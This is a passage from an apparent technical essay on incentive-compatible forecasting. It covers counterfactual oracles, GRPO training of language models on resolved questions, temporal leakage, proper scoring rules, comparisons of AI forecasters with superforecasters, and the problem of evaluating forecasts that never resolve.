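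An oracle that was rewarded for published answers would do better to say 10.5, since that forecast makes the profit exactly 10.5. So the counterfactual oracle gives up some accuracy to remove the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts. This is a good trade if the question is about a danger that people will try to prevent. For example, a forecast of the damage a flood would do if nobody were warned is useful even though the warning will make it wrong.

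The oracle learns slowly, because only hidden answers produce a score. If the draw hides 1% of the answers, 1,000 scored examples require about 100,000 questions. People must also do without the answer whenever the draw hides it. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

A company also cannot use the oracle to avoid testing its options. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. A company comparing solar and wind would have to build each in some of the cases where the advice is hidden. The company would therefore still have to choose at random, but only when the draw has hidden the advice.

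When asked which of several events is most likely, the oracle can name one and state its probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke score that probability with a rule that gives an honest oracle a higher expected score when the event it names is more likely, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely event. The simplest such rule is the one Othman and Sandholm use for recommendations.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later variant in which the answer is hidden only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. But the oracle's forecasts then depend on how well its model represents a world where its answers are hidden, and there are no longer any real hidden cases to correct the model.

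### Reports that influence their own grade

Armstrong and O'Rourke's design depends on an automatic scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate. Paid advice often has no such system. If a company asks a language model to read a contractor's report and judge whether the advice was good, the contractor could raise the grade by writing a persuasive report.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes *settlement factorization*, under which an adviser's report may affect the company's decision but should have no further effect on the label once that decision is fixed. The label is the recorded result that determines the adviser's payment, and it could come from hidden tests or a later audit, for example. Using a second language model as the judge isn't enough if that model reads the report or a summary the adviser wrote.

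Complete separation may be impractical, so Della Penna calculates how much a leak can weaken the incentive to be honest. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the label probabilities with and without the leak. For a yes-or-no label, this distance is the difference in the probability of yes. Let L be the most that changing the label can change the payment for a given report. If honesty would earn an adviser γ more than a particular lie without the leak, it still earns at least γ − 2Lε more with the leak.

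The factor of two arises because the leak can both lower the payment for honesty and raise the payment for the lie. Suppose an adviser calls yes or no and earns 1 if the call matches the label, and that without a leak the label is equally likely to be yes or no. Each call should then earn 0.5 on average. If the judge becomes five percentage points more likely to choose yes whatever the adviser says, calling yes earns 0.55 and calling no earns 0.45. The difference is 0.10, which equals 2Lε, so no smaller bound would hold in general. If the judge favors yes only when the adviser calls yes, the difference is 0.05.

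For probability forecasts, the bound protects against large lies but not small ones. Under the Brier rule, L is 1 and a lie lowers the expected score by the square of its size, so a leak of half a percentage point can't make it profitable to misreport by more than ten points. The bound isn't useful for the logarithmic score unless the organizer caps the payments, which otherwise have no lower limit.

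An adviser may also gain up to D from changing the decision. Honesty is then safe if its payment advantage exceeds D + 2Lε. Multiplying all payments by ten makes D relatively less important, but it also multiplies the damage from a leak by ten. So a company can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision by paying more, but it can't fix a corruptible judge that way. It has to reduce the leak, for example by basing the payment on an independent audit in a random share of cases. Auditing half of them halves the effective leak.

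## Training forecasting models on questions that resolve later

The simplest way to stop an adviser's report from affecting the recorded result is to record the result first. Developers can do this with a language model by giving it only news from before some past date and asking about a later event whose outcome they can look up. They score the answer with a proper scoring rule and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

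For a model in training, q is the share of questions that resolve yes among all those the model couldn't tell apart. This definition doesn't require the model to have a private belief that it might misreport. A strictly proper reward is highest on average when the model reports q. Training can still go wrong if information about the outcome leaks into the model's input, or if the training algorithm alters the reward before using it.

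### Learning from events that have already happened

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. For each example, they froze an archive of English-language news at a date t. An automated system used only the articles up to t to write a yes-or-no question that would resolve days or weeks later. The model received dated news and the question, reasoned in writing, and then gave a probability. It did this four times per question, and the four probabilities could differ because a language model's output is partly random.

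A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read sources published after t and recorded whether the event had happened. It never saw the forecasts, and training didn't change it. Each forecast received a logarithmic score, with probabilities kept between 0.001 and 0.999 so that no forecast could score minus infinity. The training algorithm then made the reasoning behind the better-scoring forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the others less likely. With 32 questions per update, one pass through the 5,120 training questions takes 160 updates.

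Every outcome was on record before training began, so the model's forecasts couldn't affect which questions resolved, but the answers still could. Turtel and colleagues discarded questions that the second model couldn't resolve with confidence, which may have removed more questions answered no than yes. Questions written from news articles also have biases.

They also argue that the second model's mistakes only add noise, but those mistakes change which forecast scores best, even when it mislabels yeses and noes at the same rate. If it mislabels 5% of each, a forecasting model scores best on average by reporting 6.8% for an event with a 2% chance.

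A model can train on past events instead of future ones because the expected score depends only on the report and on q, not on when the event happens, provided that the model has the same information in both cases. Using past events is faster because the algorithm needs scores for forecasts by the current version of the model. If the outcomes for each of the 160 updates took three weeks to arrive, training would take more than nine years.

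### Temporal leakage

Temporal leakage occurs when a model meant to forecast from date t has information from after t. The model may have learned the information from its original training text, or it may find it in the documents it reads. For example, a news site may update an article after t without changing the date at the top.

A proper scoring rule does not protect against leakage, because a model with access to the answer scores best by reporting it. Leakage can also distort forecasts on questions where nothing leaked. Suppose 30% of a certain kind of question resolve yes, and in half of those cases the archive contains an article that an editor updated after the event. A model that finds such an article can report 1. When it finds none, the chance of yes is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%, so it learns to report 18%. In live use no such articles exist yet, so the model will report 18% when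 it should report 30%.

Turtel and colleagues excluded articles with missing or ambiguous dates and used only events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training text ends. This relies on the cutoff being right, because the model, Qwen3, came out in spring 2025, after the training questions, which date from July 2024 to January 2025. But the model doesn't seem to have known many answers before its forecasting training. Its Brier loss was 0.247 on 293 Metaculus questions dated February 2025 or later, close to the 0.25 it would have received by always answering 50%.

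A model's release date is a safer boundary than its stated training cutoff. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches for its own evidence, and used only events from after the model's public release. Its searches returned stored copies of articles dated no later than the forecast, so it couldn't see later changes to live web pages. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) built a tool that opens Wikipedia articles as they stood on the forecast date, which was slower and more expensive.

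*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that prompting a model to forget later events doesn't reproduce real ignorance. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built a system to detect leaks in their model's searches and tested the model on prediction markets that were still open. The outcome of an open market can't leak, but researchers have to wait for the market to resolve.

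### What the training achieved

The table compares the trained model with three untrained alternatives on the Metaculus questions and on 500 questions that the same automated process generated. To measure calibration error, Turtel and colleagues sorted the forecasts into ten bins and averaged the gaps between each bin's mean forecast and its share of questions that resolved yes.

| Model | Brier loss, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier loss, generated | Calibration error, generated |
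|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven forecasts by the same model | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times its size. The smaller model had learned only from generated questions, so its result on Metaculus shows that the improvement carried over to questions written by people.

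Much of the improvement may have come from better calibration rather than a better understanding of events. Shifting the untrained model's forecasts in each bin by that bin's average error would have cut its Brier loss on Metaculus by at least 0.047, the square of its calibration error. That would have brought the loss down to about 0.20, more than two thirds of the way to the trained model's 0.179. This shift is calculated from the questions' outcomes, so a correction chosen beforehand would probably help less. Turtel and colleagues didn't include such a correction in their comparisons.

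### How scores become updates

Their training algorithm was a version of group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems. A language model assigns a probability to every response it could write. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning samples a response, gives it a reward, and raises or lowers its probability in proportion to the reward. Over many samples, this increases the model's expected reward, but the updates are very noisy. Brier scores are never positive, for instance, so every imperfect forecast would become less likely, and the model would learn only from the differences between these reductions.

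The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, so that responses that score above it become more likely and the rest less likely. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of G responses to the same question and uses their average reward, which Levy says reduces memory use by about 40%. The *advantage* of response i is Rᵢ − R̄, where Rᵢ is its reward and R̄ is the group average.

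Subtracting the average keeps the honest report optimal. The average includes Rᵢ itself, and separating it out gives

Rᵢ − R̄ = (1 − 1/G) · (Rᵢ − average reward of the other responses).

The probability in response i doesn't affect the other responses' rewards, just as a trader's report under a market scoring rule doesn't affect the score subtracted from the trader's own. The only other change is the factor 1 − 1/G, which is 3/4 for a group of four. It makes each update smaller but doesn't change its average direction. Ye and colleagues prove this for any strictly proper score and any number of possible outcomes.

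### Why dividing by the standard deviation changes the target

Standard GRPO then divides each advantage by σ + ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is fairly harmless on a mathematics problem, where the correct answer is the same every time, but in forecasting σ depends on the outcome.

Suppose a question has a true probability of 0.3, and the model currently reports 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 equally often. The table shows each report's Brier score and its average advantage in a large group.

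| Report | Score if yes | Score if no | Average advantage, mean subtracted | Average advantage, also divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.04 | −0.003 | +0.43 |
| 0.3 | −0.49 | −0.09 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.16 | −0.003 | −0.54 |

When the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the honest report is the only one with a positive expected advantage. When it also divides by the standard deviation, 0.2 has the largest expected advantage. The standard deviation of the three scores is 0.114 if the answer is yes and 0.049 if it is no, so the division gives advantages from a yes less than half their previous weight relative to those from a no.

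Ye and colleagues give the general formula for large groups. If outcome k has probability q(k), and the scores have standard deviation σ(k) when k happens, the update pushes the model towards

q(k) / (σ(k) + ε),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example, yes gets 0.3/0.114 = 2.6 and no gets 0.7/0.049 = 14.2, so the new target is 2.6/16.8, or about 0.16. This is a tilted belief with 1/(σ(k) + ε) in place of the chance that the question resolves.

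The tilt gets worse as training continues. If the reports cluster closely around some value p, the ratio of σ for a yes to σ for a no is about (1 − p)/p under any smooth, strictly proper rule. A proper rule needs this imbalance because the rarer answer, when it happens, has to make a bigger difference to the score. Dividing by σ removes the imbalance, so the odds of the target become the true odds multiplied by p/(1 − p). If the true probability is 0.3 and the reports start there, the target is about 0.16. Once the reports reach 0.16, the target falls to about 0.07, and then to about 0.03. If the true probability is above one half, the target moves towards 1 in the same way.

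In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this behaviour in experiments with yes-or-no outcomes. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and trained a minimal model that could give probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. With standard GRPO and a log score, the model ended up answering 0.01 in every category with a true probability below one half and 0.99 in every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they left out the division by σ. PPO, which doesn't include this division, also produced good calibration.

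They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a particular gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The two versions put almost the same share of forecasts on the right side of 50% (67% and 68%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Dividing by σ doesn't bias the target if a question's label is a fixed number. Levy used the current prices of 512 heavily traded questions on Polymarket, a large prediction market, as labels, so training didn't have to wait for the outcomes. Using prices also removes the luck in single outcomes. For example, 1/6 is the right forecast that a die will show a six, but a forecast of zero scores better on most rolls. After this training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the market's prices more closely than Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger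 model. However, a model trained on prices also learns the market's mistakes.

Levy concludes that prices make better labels than outcomes. The comparison may understate the value of outcomes, because Levy's formula for GRPO divides by σ, which skews training only when the outcome is uncertain. In a simulation with random outcomes, one run learned nearly as well as a model trained on the true probabilities, while another learned little more than how to format its answers.

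### Training a model to search as well as forecast

Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet using GRPO without the division. They started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, and let it search a news archive, read articles and run calculations before forecasting. The 1,028 training events came from Polymarket, and the model forecast each one on several dates before it resolved, giving 3,965 forecasting tasks. The same outcome can be used to score every forecast for an event, because each forecast gets its own Brier score and the best report on each date depends only on the information the model has by then.

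AlphaBet's Brier loss sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the yes-or-no figures for Qwen3. On 230 later Polymarket events, training reduced the loss from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every option an equal probability would have scored 0.771. The share of forecasts whose most likely option was correct rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. On FutureX, a separate forecasting benchmark, the loss fell from 0.612 to 0.528.

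Training on several forecast dates per event improved the results. A version trained on only one date per event reached 0.668 on the Polymarket events. The gain from using several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the close and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Letting the model keep a notebook from one date to the next didn't improve the results, perhaps because the model wasn't rewarded for writing notes that helped later forecasts.

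The model could have improved by finding better evidence or by turning evidence into better probabilities. To separate these effects, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave each set to several models that couldn't search. The trained model's articles lowered these models' losses by 0.011 to 0.016 compared with the untrained model's articles. Using the trained model instead of the untrained one to read the same articles lowered the loss by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from judging probabilities better. Even without articles, the trained model's loss was 0.035 lower than the untrained model's.

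They also trained versions with the division by σ to test its effect. With a Brier reward, the loss was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. About half of that gap came from formatting failures. Out of 3,188 forecasts, the version with the division produced 121 unusable ones and the other produced three, and each unusable forecast received the worst possible loss of 2. With a log reward, the loss was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, and formatting failures had little effect on the comparison because the two versions had 10 and 13 unusable forecasts. The share of correct top choices didn't differ significantly in either pair.

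In both tests, the division made the forecasts too extreme. The theory doesn't guarantee this when there are more than two outcomes, because the tilt can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes. The tilt does make forecasts more extreme if the more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations.

For forecasting questions with no list of options, a training method called OpenForecaster asks the model for an answer and its confidence in it. A plain Brier score would fail because a model could get a perfect score by naming an absurd answer with zero confidence. The reward, as Ye and colleagues reproduce it, therefore adds a bonus for a correct answer, like Othman and Sandholm's rule for recommending an action.

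### Does it matter which proper rule supplies the reward?

All strictly proper rules have the same best report, but they differ in how much they penalize particular mistakes. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with each of five rules. They used the same 7,076 training questions for each rule and didn't divide by σ.

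Besides the log and Brier scores, they tried the spherical score, which is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability. Without the divisor, this would be the improper linear score. The other two rules come from the beta family, which lets the designer choose the probabilities at which errors matter most. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to errors around a probability of 0.125, and Beta(8,8) to errors around 0.5.

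The table shows the results on 965 test questions. The last column is the chance that a random question that resolved yes received a higher forecast than a random question that resolved no.

| Training reward | Brier loss | Log score | Calibration error | Chance of correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
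| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

All five rules improved the model. For comparison, 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, and forecasting 28.5% for every question would have produced a Brier loss of 0.204.

Beta(8,8) did worst on calibration, probably because it gives so little weight to low probabilities. It penalizes a small error near 0.1 about 1,300 times less than the same error near 0.5. Only 27% of the training questions resolved yes, so many of the right forecasts would have been low, and the rule gave almost no extra reward for getting them exactly right. The rule is still strictly proper, but a finite amount of training can't find the best report if the reward barely changes around it.

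The smaller differences between the rules are less reliable, because most of the results come from one training run per rule and a different random seed can change the outcome. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three seeds each, the average Brier loss was 0.1651 for log and 0.1662 for Brier, the opposite of their order in the first comparison. Individual runs ranged from about 0.164 to 0.168 under either rule. Log training still had the lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066, although its worst run had a higher calibration error than the best Brier run.

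The difference was clearer in a statistical model of the errors. The Brier-trained models made more use of relevant information, but their forecasts were also noisier and more biased. Brier training might therefore be better for someone who can average many forecasts, and log training for someone who will act on a single forecast. Averaging removes noise but not bias. The evidence comes from one base model and one set of questions, with the same training settings for every scoring rule.

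### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about level with the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the usual design as a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Most of the leading systems are not models trained only on outcomes. Many also combine several forecasts. Alur and colleagues found that language models' forecasts are too close to 50%, so the last step of their system moves the combined forecast further away from it.

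The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's questions are about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier loss of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in late 2026.

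In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecast on questions from prediction markets.

But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions, so a system can do well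 by copying it. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters, had beaten that price.

Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same live questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

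Bots have also done well in open competition. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026. De Neufville had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best humans, and has since worked with an AI forecasting company.

It is harder to judge how good the models trained on outcomes are, because neither Turtel's group nor Ye's tested them against top human forecasters. On the Polymarket events, AlphaBet's loss was 0.626, almost the same as the 0.624 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger general model that has since been overtaken. Both did worse than the market. On average, the market price implied a probability for the actual outcome about 1.5 times AlphaBet's.

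The near tie with humans may not hold for the conditional forecasts that a decision maker needs. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to in November thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

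## What scores on resolved questions say about those that never resolve

Researchers trained the models in the previous section on questions that resolved within days, weeks or months, and tested them on similar questions. People also want forecasts about things nobody will check, such as sea levels in 2080, the contents of a secret treaty, or the profit a company would have made if it had built wind farms instead of solar farms.

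Sort the questions into kinds. If there are nₖ questions of kind k, each resolves with probability πₖ, and a forecaster's average expected score on them is Sₖ, then the forecaster's expected total is

Σ nₖ · πₖ · Sₖ.

A kind of question with πₖ = 0 adds nothing to the total. Two forecasters who agree about next year but disagree completely about 2080 therefore earn the same scores under any scoring rule if scoring ends before 2080. The argument for full support over actions also applies to kinds of question.

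### An expert who can't tell, and a model that never sees

An expert who can't tell which questions will be checked has a reason to be honest about all of them. Training, however, changes a model only through the scored questions, whether or not the model can predict which ones will resolve. If those questions were chosen at random, a model that does well on them should do about as well on the rest. If the training set leaves out a whole kind of question, the model's answers to that kind depend on how well the habits it learned from other questions carry over.

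A forecasting habit that barely affects scores on resolved questions can cause large errors on questions that never resolve. If an event has a 2% chance of happening in any given year, it has about a 0.17% chance of happening within a month and a 45% chance within 30 years. On the one-month question, a model that always answers zero has an expected Brier score only about three millionths worse than if it gave the true probability, which is far too small a difference for training to correct. On the 30-year question, the difference is about 0.2. A model that correctly accumulated small risks over time would avoid this mistake, but questions that resolve within a month barely test that ability.

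### From short horizons to long ones

Nobody has directly tested whether training on short-term questions produces good forecasts decades ahead, because the test would take decades. In the Polymarket data that Ye and colleagues used for AlphaBet, the median time between a forecast and the market's close was eight days in training and six in the final test.

Paleka and colleagues also point out, in their paper on evaluation pitfalls, that a model trained on events in random order may learn who won an election before it has to forecast the primaries. Training in date order prevents this, but then the model always knows what happened just before each question and so only practises short-range forecasting.

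*Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence. It studies models that predict the next state of a physical system and feed each prediction back in to get the one after. It proves that the best settings for short horizons give worse long-range forecasts, while the best settings for long horizons also work well on short ones. This could happen because an error of 1% per step is hard to notice after one step, but if it compounds, the forecast is 2.7 times too high after 100. The proof doesn't cover a language model that reads the news and writes down a probability.

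Language models that forecast well at short horizons don't always do so at longer ones. In *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), two leading models that saw only a series of past numbers did better at short horizons than the simple method of repeating the last season's values. They lost this advantage at medium and long horizons, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, did 7.1% worse than the simple method at medium horizons and 4.9% worse at long ones. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained on stock forecasting scored 56.4 on short horizons, against 48.9 for the general model GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 led by 57.4 to 52.3 on long horizons, so anyone who chose between the two on short-horizon results would have picked the worse long-range forecaster.

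### From one source of questions to another

The evidence on new sources is better. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster, the system for questions without a list of options, on about 52,000 questions that a language model wrote from five news outlets' articles, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They tested it on 302 questions from five other outlets, with answers from May to August 2025, after the training data ended. OpenForecaster, with 8 billion parameters, got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is fifteen times larger. Training also improved its calibration on general knowledge and science tests that involve no forecasting.

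Skill carried over less well when the question format changed. In a separate experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained the same base model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, 20,000 open-ended ones, or 10,000 of each. They scored the open-ended answers with a rule that gives zero for an answer with no confidence. The untrained model scored −0.009. Open-ended training raised this to 0.086 and the mixture to 0.065, but yes-or-no training raised it only to 0.004. Open-ended training alone didn't improve the model's yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus either. If changing "who will win?" to "will X win?" can block most of the benefit, it isn't safe to assume that skill on questions about next month will carry over to questions about 2080.

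On the main test, scores also fell gradually from May to August, even though the models could always read articles published up to a month before each question resolved. The trained model scored better than its untrained version throughout, but four months is a short period to extrapolate from.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Even when nobody knows the answers, forecasts can contradict each other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned such contradictions into a score. Suppose a model gives an event a 0.5 probability and, when asked separately, gives a 0.6 probability that it won't happen. Treat the two forecasts as prices in two markets with logarithmic scoring. A trader can move the first price to 0.45 and the second to 0.55 and earn about 0.01 whether or not the event happens. For forecasts a and b, the largest guaranteed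 profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)),

which is zero when a and b add up to one. Paleka and colleagues defined ten checks of this sort and compared each model's contradictions with its Brier loss on questions that had resolved. A positive correlation in the table means that the more consistent models were also more accurate.

| Check | Consistent forecasts satisfy | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
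|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional | P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did best, but the sample of models was small, and models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier losses. The combined consistency score was therefore only slightly more informative than an exam that doesn't test forecasting.

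Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so that people can compare long-range forecasters now. But they measured the correlations with accuracy on questions that resolved within a few months in 2024. Using the checks to judge accuracy in 2028 assumes that those correlations hold at longer horizons, which is the kind of assumption the checks were meant to make unnecessary.

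Chandak and colleagues ran these checks on their trained model. The main text of their paper reports improvements of 44% on the trading measure and 19% on a statistical measure. The detailed results show improvements of only 15% and 4%, and the model's result on the negation check got 46% worse on the trading measure.

A contradiction between forecasts proves that at least one is wrong, but forecasts that don't contradict each other can still all be wrong. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. More consistency checks would catch this, but none would catch a forecaster who is wrongly certain that a world war will start in 2031 and correctly derives every other probability from that belief.

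### Making forecasts consistent

Removing the contradictions doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and replaces its answers with the trader's corrected prices. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks they corrected for, but not reliably on the others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. The trader's guaranteed profit is also a guaranteed improvement in the total log score of the group of answers, but not in the score of each answer, and the forecaster reports only one of them.

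In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a model puts 40% on a candidate winning by at least one point and 50% on the same candidate winning by at least five. The second probability can't exceed the first, and the smallest correction moves both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the correction reduces the total squared error from 0.04 to 0.025, but it makes the first forecast, which was correct, too high.

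Contradictions like this are still common. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 a question and its opposite separately, the sum of the two probabilities was typically about 22 percentage points away from 100%. However, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simple checks that compare outcomes of the same event.

They then trained a smaller model to read a group of related forecasts, with the reasoning behind each, and revise them together. The training rewarded accuracy on the original questions, whose outcomes were known. For the related questions, which a language model had written, it rewarded only consistency and staying close to the first forecast.

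| Method | Change in Brier loss | Change in contradictions among outcomes that must add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest consistent correction | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Model trained on outcomes and consistency | −9.3% | −86% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were the least accurate of the four. The best method needed known outcomes as well as consistency.

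Requiring a model's forecasts to be consistent can extend what it learns from resolved questions to other questions, but only as far as logic connects them. If a model learns to give an event a 5% chance of happening by 2030, it must also give a 95% chance that the event won't happen by then. For the same event by 2080, consistency requires only a probability of at least 5%.

### Paying to resolve a random few

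If someone can find the missing answers with enough money or effort, we learn more from checking a random sample of them than from any of these indirect tests. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of prediction markets that people opened on whether they would achieve their own goals, shows how much even a few missing answers can matter. Among the 92% of markets that resolved yes or no, people succeeded 4.5 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. If the rest had all resolved no, the gap would have been 7.9 points. If they had all resolved yes, the average price would have been almost exactly right. The range is eight points wide because 8% of the answers are missing, and with 99% missing it would be 99 points wide.

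Random selection avoids this. Suppose an organizer has 10,000 forecasts, pays to resolve a random 1% of them, and finds that scores vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error of the mean score, which measures how far it is likely to be from the mean over all 10,000, is

0.25 / √100 = 0.025.

A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 0.05 either side of the estimate. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of resolved questions, so resolving 100 out of a million would give nearly the same precision. To halve the error, the organizer must resolve four times as many questions.

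An error of 0.025 is small enough to identify a terrible forecaster but too large to tell two good ones apart. Scoring both on the same questions helps, because chance then affects their scores in much the same way. Suppose every question has a true probability of 0.7, and one forecaster always says 0.7 while the other says 0.6. The first forecaster's expected lead is 0.01 per question, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It would take 336 resolved questions for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

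Bosse and colleagues had an expert resolve a random sample of 100 of their 1,499 forecasting questions by hand to check the AI system that had resolved them all. Each question took the expert 13 minutes on average, so the sample took about 22 hours, and the full set would have taken about 325. The expert found four mistakes, which gave an estimated error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%).

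A random sample can still miss a rare kind of question. If 50 of the 10,000 questions are about disease outbreaks, a sample of 100 has about a 60% chance of including none of them. An average loss of 0.8 on outbreak questions, instead of 0.2, would raise the forecaster's overall average by only 0.003, far less than the standard error.

The organizer can fix this with stratified sampling, which means drawing a separate random sample from each kind of question. Suppose they resolve 20 of the outbreak questions and 80 of the other 9,950. Each resolved outbreak question then represents 2.5 questions, and each of the others represents about 124, so the organizer weights their scores by those numbers. Otherwise, outbreaks would make up 20% of the average instead of 0.5%. The weighting raises the standard error of the overall mean slightly, from 0.025 to 0.028, but the organizer also gets a separate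 estimate for outbreaks with a standard error of at most 0.056.

Stratified sampling works only if the organizer thinks of the rare kind of question beforehand and can find the answers. The organizer can pay for a replication or a search through obscure records, but can't find out the sea level in 2080 any sooner by spending more. The organizer also can't find out what a rejected action would have led to unless someone takes it.

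### Learning from records of chosen actions

Companies and hospitals have large records of what they did and what followed, and a model can learn from these records to forecast the effects of actions. Each record contains the result of the action somebody chose and nothing about the alternatives.

Suppose a hospital treats 500 severe and 500 mild cases of an illness. A drug raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both groups. Doctors give it to 90% of patients with severe cases and 10% of those with mild ones.

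| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 225 of 450 (50%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Mild | 45 of 50 (90%) | 360 of 450 (80%) |
| All | 270 of 500 (54%) | 380 of 500 (76%) |

A model without data on how ill the patients are gets its best score by forecasting 54% with the drug and 76% without it. Those forecasts are right about the patients in the records, but they make a useful drug look harmful. A model with data on severity learns the correct figures for each group. If the hospital recorded each patient's chance of getting the drug, it can also divide each result by the chance of the treatment that patient received. This gives a recovery rate of (225/0.9 + 45/0.1)/1,000 = 70% with the drug and 60% without it.

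Neither correction works if the doctors never give the drug to mild patients. A model that predicts the drug would cure every mild patient fits the records as well as one that predicts it would kill them all.

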